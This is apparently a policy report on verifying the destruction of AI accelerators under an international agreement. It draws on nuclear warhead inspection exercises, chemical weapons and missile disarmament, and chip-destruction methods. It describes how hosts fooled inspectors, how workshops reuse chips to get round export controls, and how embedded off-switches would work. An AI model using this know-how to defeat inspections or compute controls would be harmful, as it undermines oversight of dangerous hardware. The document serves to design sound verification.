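Attribute checks are usually done on plutonium because it gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, which reveal its presence and its mix of isotopes. Weapons-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, with little plutonium-240. The exact mix may be secret, so the inspector learns only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold. The check can also include a threshold for mass.

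Attributes are easy to agree on but fairly easy to fake. If the mass threshold is 2 kilograms and the real warhead contains 4, the host could put a 2-kilogram lump of weapons-grade plutonium in the container, pass every test, and keep the warhead and some of its spare plutonium. A higher threshold would require more plutonium for the fake, but would also reveal more about the real warhead.

Templates are much harder to fool. A detector records the radiation pattern of one warhead, and later warheads of the same type have to match it closely. A lump of plutonium in the wrong shape, or behind the wrong thickness of metal, should fail. But if the original was a fake, identical fakes will pass, which specialists call the initialization problem. Inspectors can partly solve this by choosing the original themselves from missiles on active duty, since a country would weaken its own defenses by deploying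 fakes.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on attribute checks in the Trilateral Initiative. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes it as a program to show how the IAEA could verify weapons material while it was still in classified form. The partners built prototype instruments, but neither country ever submitted such material to the inspections they had designed. The checks would have begun after dismantlement, so they could not have shown that a particular warhead had been taken apart. Under a separate agreement, the United States monitored Russia from 1993 to 2013 as Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from its weapons stockpile into reactor fuel.

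### A device both sides can trust

Both attribute and template checks produce secret data, so the detector has to be behind an information barrier. British and Norwegian laboratories began building one together in 2007. It consists of a germanium gamma-ray detector and a battery-powered electronic unit. The unit analyzes the gamma rays, turns on a green light if they match the declaration or a red light if they don't, and deletes the data.

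A device that shows only a single light is easy for its builder to rig. The host could add a hidden switch that always turns the light green, and the inspectors could add a hidden memory chip that stores the secret measurements. Each side would therefore reject a device that the other had made alone. Using two devices, one built by each side, would not help because the host would still have to expose the warhead to the inspectors' device.

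The British and Norwegian teams therefore designed the unit jointly, using ordinary commercial parts in replaceable modules. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the host to swap any module and take the removed one away to examine. After the measurement, they can examine every module except the one that processed the data, which the host keeps in case it still holds secrets. The teams also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, to learn which was easier to check for tampering.

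In 2012, Norway and the United Kingdom tested the unit on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, and then improved its accuracy. They still call it a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. The unit can confirm that weapons-grade plutonium is present, but not that the plutonium is in a warhead.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that applies the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to a physical object, so that the warhead's secret design is never recorded. The host first secretly loads each of a set of neutron detectors with a starting count of bubbles, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. The host then places the warhead between a neutron source and the detectors, and each neutron that registers adds a bubble.

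Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 counts. At one position, the trusted warhead would let through enough neutrons to add 1,200 counts, so the host preloads 3,800. A genuine copy brings the total to 5,000, give or take about 71 from random variation. A fake that adds 1,500 brings it to 5,300, and the excess of 300 is more than four times the normal variation. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees about 5,000 at every position. That total was known in advance, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

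The host could try to cheat by preloading the detectors with a count of 3,500 to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly picks which set to use on the trusted warhead and which to use on the one being tested. A host that has tailored one set to a fake has a 50% chance of being caught each time. Over five rounds with fresh detectors, the chance of being caught at least once is 97%.

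The method still needs a trusted warhead, so it does not solve the initialization problem. It also protects only an honest host, because the readings from a fake warhead reveal how it differs from a real one. A team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the principle in 2016 on patterns of steel and aluminum cubes, which are far simpler than a warhead.

### Telling real warheads from fakes

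The best figures on how often inspectors are fooled come from Field Test FT-34, a US test from 1967. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, it was part of a program that the US Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set up in 1963 to try out disarmament measures. The United States was then proposing that it and the Soviet Union destroy nuclear weapons and transfer the uranium to peaceful use, and the test examined how Soviet inspectors might check that this had been done.

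The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a test that ran from June to October at four weapons plants, in Texas, Colorado, Kentucky and Tennessee. The plants processed 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes in four identical batches. The 26 inspectors were nearly all serving military officers with experience in nuclear weapons or chemistry, and had ten days' training. They worked in teams of two or four and did not see the weapons being taken apart.

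The organizers gave the teams four levels of access. Each included everything allowed at the level below.

| Access to the weapons | Real weapons identified | Fakes identified | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and weigh the outside | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Look through open access doors, use Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| Take photographs, use neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 92% | 53% | 60 |
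| Examine X-ray images | 95% | 62% | 112 |

The last column counts classified facts exposed during the whole process, including some that came up more than once.

At the lowest level, 48% of the inspectors' answers were correct, less than the 56% they would have scored by calling every weapon real. They were supposed to call a weapon real unless they had a reason to think otherwise, and the agency suspected that some of them were guessing.

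These scores depend partly on how good the fakes were. The organizers had designed one of the four types, a converted training warhead for the Hawk missile, to pass even the X-ray check, so they expected inspectors with full information to catch at most 75% of the fakes. The other three types contained plutonium or uranium in the wrong place or form. One, for example, was a practice bomb with a plutonium ball hung in foam inside it. A state trying to protect its arsenal could presumably build better fakes.

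In a separate exercise on paper, specialists from weapons laboratories identified every weapon correctly when they had complete information about the disassembly. Nobody tested this level of access in the field. The agency concluded that inspectors need complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably certain, but that a host has to limit them to a superficial look to keep its secrets.

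The inspectors also failed to keep track of the material. They compared the weight of each batch with the weight of everything that came out of it, and in the worst case the totals differed by 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms). That was only 3% of the batch's weight, but it equaled 93% of the weight of the uranium and plutonium recovered from one batch. Unreliable scales, losses in smelting and errors in converting units all contributed. A host could have removed most of the nuclear material without causing a larger discrepancy than these ordinary errors did.

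The inspectors did even worse in the host's laboratories, where they had to confirm the purity and isotopic mix of the recovered metal. Technicians secretly swapped chemicals while inspectors watched, or adjusted an instrument by remote control. The technicians interfered with 187 of 504 laboratory operations, and the inspectors caught seven, mostly because equipment had malfunctioned or a technician had made a mistake. Three professional scientists from the Tennessee plant then repeated part of the work and caught none. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of any laboratory they rely on.

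Inspectors learned secrets in ways the host might not have expected. They worked out the dimensions of plutonium cores from the empty containers made to hold them. They could measure the antenna on the outside of one weapon, which revealed the frequency of its radar fuse. One team picked up a tiny radioactive sample from a supposedly clean work area, and analyzing it revealed another classified fact.

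The test took about 43 person-years. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967) records that the commission's own staff had doubted its value. It was more useful than they expected because it measured how often inspectors are wrong, which few later exercises have done.

### Keeping track of the warhead

More recent exercises have concentrated on the chain of custody. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes one in which the two countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state with ten "Odin" bombs left, and the United Kingdom played "Luvania", an inspecting country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors visited a mock weapons laboratory in Norway in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantlement of one bomb. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

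The inspectors swept the rooms, sealed containers and exits, and checked everyone and everything that passed in or out. The host's staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The information barrier gave a green light all four times they used it. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process.

The exercise also revealed several practical problems. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal vehicles to their satisfaction. Covers over secret tools could have concealed a shielded container. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. The two sides only simulated checking most of the equipment for tampering, so the exercise provides little evidence of how well the system would work if the host had rigged it.

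The inspectors carefully tracked the object through the whole process, but nothing they did could confirm that it was an Odin bomb. They had to accept the host's word about its identity, backed by some documents.

They had also had a cooperative host. In December 2010 Britain and Norway repeated an early visit at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, this time with Norway as the inspector and a British host told to put security first. The host withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made, and descriptions of the building were ambiguous. The Norwegian team could not identify the routes by which material might leave or judge whether its seals would work, and it left without a suitable inspection plan.

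Germany and France organized the next large exercises, called NuDiVe, at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research center. In September 2019, participants from 11 countries played inspectors, hosts and evaluators (Global Partnership, an international forum on weapons of mass destruction, lists 13). Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, who were among the organizers, concluded in *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2020) that countries with and without nuclear weapons can verify disarmament together. But the 2022 exercise suggests that success is less certain.

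In that exercise, held from 4 to 8 April 2022, seven inspectors faced seven hosts from the invented state of "Ipindovia". The stand-in warhead contained barium and californium that imitated about 50 grams of plutonium. The organizers added more advanced equipment this time, according to the University of Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*. A gamma-ray camera searched the dismantlement room for hidden sources. A template device from Sandia National Laboratories checked that the warhead was the one measured earlier, and an electronic fiber-optic seal recorded every opening.

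On the fourth day the host's technicians finished the mock dismantlement. The inspectors should have sealed the container of nuclear material at once, in the room they had already searched. The host suggested sealing it in an equipment room instead, and the inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader. With only one inspector watching, the container was moved unsealed to the equipment room, which nobody had checked for radiation or hidden exits. One of the two cameras in the room then froze. The terminal for the electronic seal also failed, and a technician brought in a replacement that nobody had declared free of tampering.

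The next day the inspectors said they could not confirm the dismantlement, because someone leaning over the container might have removed something, or their own colleague might have been distracted or even bribed. The hosts were sure that no material had gone missing, and both sides may have been right. The hosts had not set out to cheat, but a few minutes of carelessness had destroyed the evidence that would have proved they hadn't.

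The organizers blamed poor preparation, due in part to the pandemic, which had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand. They thought that stepping in might have made the inspection "a full success", but it would also have hidden how easily a small improvisation can undo a week's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports a similar result from an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, in which the participants' confidence was easily disrupted. The exercise was part of a longer program that also tested ways to manage inspectors' access and is covered in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017).

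### What carries over to accelerators

The initialization problem mostly disappears with accelerators, because they are commercial products. An inspector can buy an H100 from a dealer, use it as the template, and run the chip being checked to see whether it performs as it should. Inspectors can't buy chips that a company makes only for its own data centers, so they would need a sample from the host and would have to confirm that it is genuine.

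Secrecy is also easier to manage for accelerators than for warheads. A warhead's secrets are in its shape and materials, so the host can't remove them before the inspection. The most sensitive thing about a standard accelerator is usually the data it has processed. Its fast memory loses that data when the power goes off, and the host can remove or erase a server's disks before inspectors arrive. The host then has little reason to block their view, and inspectors could have the complete access that FT-34's organizers thought necessary for warheads. An information barrier would still be useful for custom chips, or for equipment that has to keep running during the check.

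Accelerators are harder to detect than plutonium. At Jülich, everything that left the area passed between two columns of detectors that could pick up 50 grams of unshielded plutonium. An accelerator that is switched off emits nothing distinctive, and it fits in a backpack. Inspectors would have to search rooms by eye and check bags and carts at the exits, as airport staff do. The closed-box approach still applies, but every sweep would take more work and be easier to get wrong.

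The world also has far more AI chips than nuclear warheads, with more than 20 million chips and about 12,000 warheads. In FT-34, a team took 25 minutes on average to examine one weapon. At that pace, a team working 2,000 hours a year would need about 21 years to examine 100,000 accelerators. Inspectors can check a sample instead, because losing track of one accelerator matters far less than losing track of one warhead.

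FT-34's laboratory results are probably the most useful warning for data centers. An inspector who reads serial numbers through the host's management software has to trust the host, much as the officers did when they watched the host's technicians analyze uranium. A timed test run is harder to rig, but the inspector has to use their own clock, since a host that controls the timing could make a slow accelerator look fast.

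## How chemical weapons and missiles were destroyed under inspection

Inspectors have watched states destroy thousands of missiles and tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, though they have never confirmed the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead under a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest model for an agreement on AI hardware. It covers the weapons that states must destroy, the plants that made them, and the conversion of some of those plants to peaceful work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections.

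### From the declaration to the scrap metal

The procedure starts with a detailed declaration by the host. *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty's rules, lists what the declaration must contain. The host gives the coordinates of each store and a diagram showing every bunker. For each type of munition, it gives the caliber, the number of items and the weight of chemical in each. It also reports transfers of more than a tonne a year since 1946, so inspectors can compare one country's exports with another's imports.

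From then on, the host may take weapons out of the store only to destroy them. Inspectors count the weapons, attach seals that would reveal any removal, and choose which munitions to tag and sample. Until the store is empty, they can return at times the host can't predict, normally with 48 hours' notice.

The host chooses how to destroy the weapons, within limits. It may not dump them in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. Armies once did all three, and inspectors would have had little to measure afterwards. The host also gives the OPCW drawings of the destruction plant, including its pipes and instruments, and the two sides settle the inspection plan long before work begins:

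| Days before destruction starts | Step |
|---|---|
| 270 | The OPCW sends the host a draft inspection plan |
| 240 | Inspectors make a first visit to see whether the plan suits the plant |
| 180 | The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of member states, finishes reviewing the plan |
| 60 | Inspectors get access to install and test their instruments |

These are the latest dates allowed. The long preparation lets inspectors find an unsuitable meter or an extra exit while it is still easy to fix.

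The host tells the inspectors in writing what is in each shipment of chemical weapons at least four hours before it leaves the store. The inspectors check the load when it arrives and count it before destruction. In a typical plant, machines drain the chemical agent from each munition, then burn the agent or break it down with other chemicals. The metal bodies go through a furnace or a cutter. Inspectors are present throughout and may check the quantity going in, the process itself, the end product and the ruined metal parts.

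Suppose the host sends 1,000 shells to be destroyed and declares that each holds 5 kilograms of mustard agent. Inspectors should count 1,000 shells, and the drained agent should weigh about 5,000 kilograms. If it weighs only 4,700, the missing 300 kilograms may have hardened inside the shells, as old mustard often does, or the host may have emptied 60 shells beforehand. Inspectors can look inside the drained shells to find out which. They also count the shells left in storage at the end of each phase, and that number plus the number destroyed should equal the original stock.

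Counting items and measuring their contents separately is a big improvement on the 1967 warhead test, in which inspectors mostly compared the weights of whole batches. The chemical rules are less reassuring about laboratory work. They allow inspectors to watch the host's chemists analyze samples, and to use the plant's own operating data if they can authenticate it. Technicians easily fooled inspectors in 1967, so independent analysis would be desirable as well, and inspectors do have the right to take their own samples.

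### Totals, delays and cost

Eight states had declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to the OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025). About 70,494 tonnes were in the most dangerous category, which includes sarin and mustard. The states also declared 417,833 empty munitions and pieces of equipment. The report names seven of the states: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria and the United States. The eighth asked the OPCW to keep its name secret, so managed access can extend even to the inspected state's identity.

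The OPCW (2023) confirmed on 7 July 2023 that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Declared stockpiles exclude weapons left over from the world wars. Japan's army, for example, abandoned more than 150,000 in China, and about 35,000 of those had yet to be destroyed at the end of 2024.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required each state to destroy 1% of its most dangerous chemical weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. The slow start gave hosts and inspectors time to learn, and no state had to disarm far ahead of its rivals. Extensions could add at most five years, so the final deadline for the original members was April 2012.

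Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, 11 years late. According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, the American work took more than 30 years. It cost around $40 billion, or roughly $1.4 million a tonne, after early estimates of less than $2 billion. Many people who lived near the depots opposed incinerators, so engineers had to develop other methods. Old munitions also leaked or jammed the machines.

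Destroying accelerators should be far cheaper and quicker than destroying chemical weapons, because they contain no nerve agent. The delays in destroying chemical weapons are still instructive because the treaty survived them. In 2011 the member states let Russia and the United States continue past the deadline in return for regular reports and visits. Inspectors at the plants could see the stock shrinking, so other governments had good reason to treat the missed deadline as an engineering problem rather than cheating.

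Inspections continued after the last weapon was destroyed. In 2024, inspectors visited the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky four times to confirm the destruction of contaminated waste.

### Closing plants and converting them

Building a destruction plant takes years, but Article V of the treaty gives a state only 90 days to close a production plant. According to OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, the host disconnects the production equipment and its utilities, including heating, cooling and electricity, and blocks the pipes with metal plates so that nobody can add chemicals. It also closes road and rail links for heavy transport. Maintenance may continue for safety, but the host may not replace any production equipment.

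Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors first visit a state's chemical weapons production plants 90 to 120 days after the treaty takes effect for that state. They check the declared inventory, including spare parts, and install seals to reveal whether anyone has restarted a plant or removed equipment. After that, they can inspect each plant up to four times a year.

Most of this would suit a powered-down data center, though inspections would need to be more frequent. Four visits a year may be enough for a plant with blocked pipes and no power, but not for a data center that could restart within a day.

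After closure, the host has ten years to destroy the plants that made the most dangerous chemicals, including the buildings. The treaty measures progress by production capacity, in tonnes a year, because counting buildings would let a state destroy its small plants first and keep the big one. Parties to an agreement on accelerators would have the same reason to count H100-equivalents. States with more than an agreed level of capacity also have to destroy the excess first, which brings the parties' capacities closer together during destruction.

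If the host and the Executive Council can't agree on how to verify the destruction, inspectors stay at the plant and monitor it continuously, so stalling brings the host closer inspection. This rule would be worth copying in an AI agreement, where a host could otherwise argue for months about where the cameras should go.

A state may ask to convert a chemical weapons plant to peaceful use, such as making medicines. It must justify the request and explain how it will prevent the plant from becoming a standby weapons factory. All the member states then decide together whether to approve the request. The state must destroy the specialized equipment and remove any special features of the building, and it may not use certain chemicals there. For ten years after conversion, inspectors can enter at any time and see every area and activity. After that, the Executive Council decides what further checks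 are needed.

By the end of 2023, the OPCW had certified 74 of the 97 declared plants as destroyed and 23 as converted. Inspectors still visited two converted plants in Libya in 2024.

Converting chemical weapons plants is the nearest precedent for moving accelerators to permitted use, but a converted plant has lost the equipment that made it dangerous, while an accelerator that serves customers with an approved model could still train a new one. The treaty has a stricter rule for production plants that a state temporarily uses to destroy weapons. Returning one to weapons production must take at least as long as reopening a closed plant. Few data centers in permitted use could meet that standard.

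### Syria's incomplete declaration

In 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention later that year, under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production plants. Ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014, and an American vessel destroyed about 600 tonnes of them at sea.

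OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals that left Syria and all 27 plants have been destroyed. It also states that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". Inspectors had raised 26 problems with the declaration since 2014 and had resolved only seven by May 2026. According to the OPCW's investigators, Syria's air force used sarin again in March 2017.

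The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors work much more freely. By July 2025 the head of the OPCW (2025) had "no doubt" that the old government had continually tried to mislead the inspectors. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, and the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others.

By May 2026, inspectors in Syria had visited over 20 locations, interviewed former weapons scientists and collected thousands of pages of documents. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some were of the type used at Ghouta. ThePrint reported that another production plant and a previously unknown ingredient for nerve agents were later discovered.

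In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, which were empty. These were the first declared weapons destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014, and inspectors found more suspicious equipment in early November, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). Later that month a Syrian minister announced that a first chemical missile had been destroyed, also under OPCW verification, according to the state news agency's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

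Even a cooperative host can destroy evidence. In January 2026 inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they didn't know where the cylinders were. The next day they said someone had removed them in December and reportedly destroyed them at a local scrapyard. The OPCW (2026) was told of an investigation. The cylinders may well be scrap, but no independent observer saw them destroyed, so inspectors can't rule out that somebody still has them.

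Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). In Libya, the new government found several hundred shells of mustard agent that Muammar Gaddafi had never declared before his fall in 2011. It took a change of government to reveal the hidden weapons in both countries, and inspectors cannot plan for that.

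An inspectorate for AI hardware could compare declarations with chipmakers' sales records, an advantage the OPCW lacked in Syria because the country made its own weapons. The inspectorate should still report separately on whether the declared accelerators were destroyed and whether the declaration was complete, as the OPCW does, so that nobody mistakes 90% of declared accelerators for 90% of all accelerators.

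### Missiles, silos and bombers

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By June 1991, after three years, they had destroyed all 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The START treaty, in force from 1994 to 2009, limited long-range missiles and bombers.

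Both treaties specified the methods in great detail:

| Item | What the owner had to do |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missile (INF) | Blow it up, or burn its stages, and crush what remained |
| Cruise missile (INF) | Cut the body in half lengthwise and cut off the wings and tail |
| Launcher truck (INF) | Cut up the launching mechanism and cut at least 78 centimeters off the back of the truck |
| Missile silo (START) | Remove the door, then blow up the top to a depth of 6 meters or dig it out to 8 |
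| Heavy bomber (START) | Cut off the wings and tail, and cut the fuselage in two |

Many of the cuts had to be made away from the joints, because a mechanic could bolt two sections back together at a joint. The same reasoning applies to accelerators, which are easy to take apart at their connectors.

Under the INF treaty, inspectors first checked the type and number of missiles, then watched their destruction and signed a report with the host. The Soviet Union could also destroy some missiles by launching them, and it destroyed 72 SS-20s this way. Before a missile was destroyed, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear warhead and guidance system. This avoided the secrecy problem of warhead dismantlement, but it let the owner keep the most valuable parts.

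START made more use of satellites. The United States cut up 365 B-52 bombers at an air base in Arizona, many of them with a six-tonne blade dropped from a crane. It left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that Russian satellites could photograph them. That was long enough to allow for many passes and cloudy weather, and it needed only some space from the host. The former Soviet states destroyed about 900 long-range missiles, 500 silos and 155 bombers with American help and money.

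Satellite images can show the wreck of a B-52, which is 48 meters long, but a broken accelerator is too small to recognize in them. Inspectors or cameras would have to be close by for the final step of an accelerator's destruction, and the remains would have to stay where inspectors could examine them.

Destroying missiles would have achieved little if factories had kept making them. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had produced the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Utah.

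Inspectors started with intermediate-range missiles before the two countries accepted inspections of their more important long-range ones, Baker notes, and there was no known major failure in the verification of these treaties. The record is not perfect, though. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had 24 SS-23s, a type the INF treaty had banned, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. Moscow replied that it had handed the missiles over before signing the treaty, while Washington accused it of bad faith. Inspectors missed the missiles because they were in countries where nobody had declared them, not because of a miscount. A rented or exported accelerator could be missed in the same way.

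New START, which took effect in 2011, gave each side more freedom to choose its methods, which led to a long dispute. To meet the treaty's limits by 2018, the United States converted some weapons instead of destroying them. It disabled 56 missile tubes on submarines and altered 41 B-52s so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Russia complained that it couldn't confirm the changes were irreversible. The United States insisted it had followed the treaty.

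A host that disables part of an accelerator, or removes its network connections, could face the same complaint. A safer approach would be for the parties to agree on the exact procedure and have the other side's engineers try to reverse it on a few samples before applying it to the rest.

The United States and Russia never settled the New START dispute. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

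## Destroying accelerators so that inspectors can confirm it

The missile and bomber treaties specified where to make each cut, but nobody has agreed on the equivalent for an accelerator. Under the MIRI draft treaty (Scher et al.), a host could destroy accelerators only under oversight and by approved methods. It would have to file a destruction certificate, and it could not salvage or resell parts without permission. The draft leaves the methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write. No state has destroyed accelerators under international inspection, so negotiators would have to borrow methods from recyclers and data security firms, which routinely destroy electronics for other reasons.

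### Why breaking the board is not enough

The most important parts of an accelerator sit close together. In NVIDIA's Blackwell, as Epoch AI explains, two large computing chips and eight stacks of memory lie side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring that connects them. Together they form the package, which the maker solders onto a circuit board. The board also carries power components and connectors, which are much easier to replace than the chips and memory. The older H100 has one computing chip, about 29 millimeters on a side, and five working stacks of memory, each roughly 10 by 11 millimeters.

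Chinese workshops already move the chips from graphics cards onto new boards. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes workers removing the computing chip and memory from a gaming card that the United States has barred from export to China, then soldering both onto a new board with a different cooler. The factory sells the bare old boards secondhand. One factory converted more than 4,000 cards in a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*, which cites the Financial Times. Khan's *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI* describes the same operation on a newer card. WhatPSU's *How Chinese Workshops Are Transforming GeForce RTX 4090 GPUs for AI Applications* reports that a blank board kit costs about $140 in China, although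 mounting the chips takes expensive tools and a lot of skill.

According to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), about a dozen small Chinese companies also repair full-size accelerators, including H100s, which the United States banned from sale in China. One company repairs up to 500 accelerators a month, at $1,400 to $2,800 each, and tests them in a room that holds 256 servers. It fixes board and memory faults, among other faults. A new H100 costs about $30,000, so the repair is worthwhile. If all dozen companies worked at that pace, they could repair 100,000 accelerators in about 17 months. Moving a package to a new board is harder than most repairs, but a government that wanted its accelerators back could pay for more workshops.

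There is less evidence that anyone can reuse an accelerator's memory separately. Thousands of tiny joints bind each memory stack to the interposer, whereas a gaming card's memory chips sit on the board. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, report that Chinese companies could get around export controls by buying memory stacks packaged with a cheap chip and then desoldering them. They suspect that the packaging firm used weak solder to make this easy, so the method might not work on an H100. A laboratory removed a stack from a recent NVIDIA accelerator for TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, but it planned to cut the stack up and study it, so the stack did not need to keep working. A host whose packages survive can move them whole, without separating the memory.

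An agreement should require the host to break the computing chip and every memory stack, which limits how large the pieces can be. A shredder that cuts scrap to 50 millimeters could let a whole H100 chip through. At 10 millimeters, the chip would end up in at least nine pieces, but a memory stack might come out almost intact. A limit of 5 millimeters would break both. A fragment of a chip would almost certainly never compute again, because a crack through the silicon severs power and signal wiring. Makers do sell chips with some faulty units switched off, but those chips are physically whole.

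### Five ways to destroy an accelerator

| Method | Could the host undo it? | Speed and cost | Pollution | What inspectors see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | Not if the bit goes through the computing chip, but memory may survive | A minute or two each, with cheap tools | A little dust | A hole in each module |
| Crushing in a press | The chip shatters, but a stack near the edge may survive | Seconds each | A little dust | A flattened module, often with a readable serial number |
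| Shredding to 5 mm | No | Fast, but the machines are costly and their blades wear out | Metal and plastic dust, which needs filters | Modules going in and fragments coming out |
| Melting | No | Cheap per tonne at an existing smelter | Toxic fumes from burning plastic, which need treatment | Only what goes in |
| Disabling circuits | Perhaps, and it is hard to be sure | Seconds each, almost free | None | Almost nothing |

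Shredding is the best single method, because inspectors can check what goes into the shredder and what comes out. However, a host could swap the modules on the way there. Drilling through the computing chips at the data center first reduces that risk, because a thief gains little by stealing a drilled module, and inspectors can still read its serial number at the shredder. Technicians should take off the heat sink before drilling so that inspectors can see where the hole is, since the host could otherwise drill beside the chip.

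Melting suits the last stage, because once the accelerators have been shredded, it no longer matters that nobody can see into the furnace. A copper smelter can recover some of the metal from the fragments.

Disabling an accelerator's circuits electronically is quick and clean, but hard for an inspector to confirm. Chipmakers already turn off parts of a chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses inside it, and a host could conceivably do the same to a whole accelerator. The inspector would see only that the accelerator does not respond, which would also happen if its software had been altered or a power component removed.

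*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more controlled way to disable future chips. Circuits within each chip would block it from working unless it had a current license signed with a private key. They would check the signature against a public key built permanently into the silicon, and the paper's example assumes about 1,000 of these circuits per chip. A chip whose license had expired would stop working but remain undamaged, and a new license would make it work again. If the license issuers deleted every copy of the private key, no chip could ever be licensed again, but they could not prove that they had kept no copy. The millions of accelerators already in use lack these circuits, so they would still have to be drilled or shredded.

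### Standards written for data

Governments and companies already follow detailed rules for destroying electronics, which negotiators might want to copy. The best known, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data on a device infeasible for a given level of effort. An organization can clear a device to protect the data against simple recovery tools, purge it to protect against laboratory techniques, or destroy it.

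BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, lists melting, pulverizing, disintegrating, incinerating and shredding as methods of destruction. A device counts as destroyed only if a laboratory could not recover its data. NIST revised its guidelines in September 2025 and removed most of the technical detail. NIST (2025) now refers organizations to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, to specifications from the National Security Agency (NSA), or to another standard they have approved.

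The NSA's rules are stricter because they protect classified information. The NSA calls for machines that cut solid-state memory into particles of about 2 millimeters, and it publishes lists of machines that have passed its tests.

NIST and the NSA wrote these rules to protect data, not to prevent the reuse of processors. One approved technique, cryptographic erase, deletes the key to an encrypted disk, which makes the data unreadable but leaves the disk working. An accelerator's fast memory loses its contents when it loses power, so a host could satisfy most of the data rules by unplugging the accelerator. A sanitization certificate is therefore no evidence that an accelerator has stopped working.

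The 2-millimeter limit is also finer than necessary. A storage chip fragment a few millimeters across may hold readable data, but a computing chip fragment that size is scrap. A 5-millimeter limit would let the machines run faster and wear out more slowly. An American host could still use a machine from the NSA's list, but Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to trust the NSA's assessment and would want to test the machine themselves.

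### From the rack to the residue

Suppose a host has agreed to destroy 1,000 H100s, which fill 125 servers. The inspectors first check each accelerator's cryptographic identity against the baseline inventory while the servers are still in their racks with power available. They also run the timed test in case the host has copied any keys.

If ten of the 1,000 accelerators are dummies, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of including at least one of them, but if there is only one dummy, the chance is 30%. Inspectors can't repeat the test after the accelerators are destroyed, so it makes sense to test all 1,000 first. Most of the effort goes into starting the servers from software the inspectors trust.

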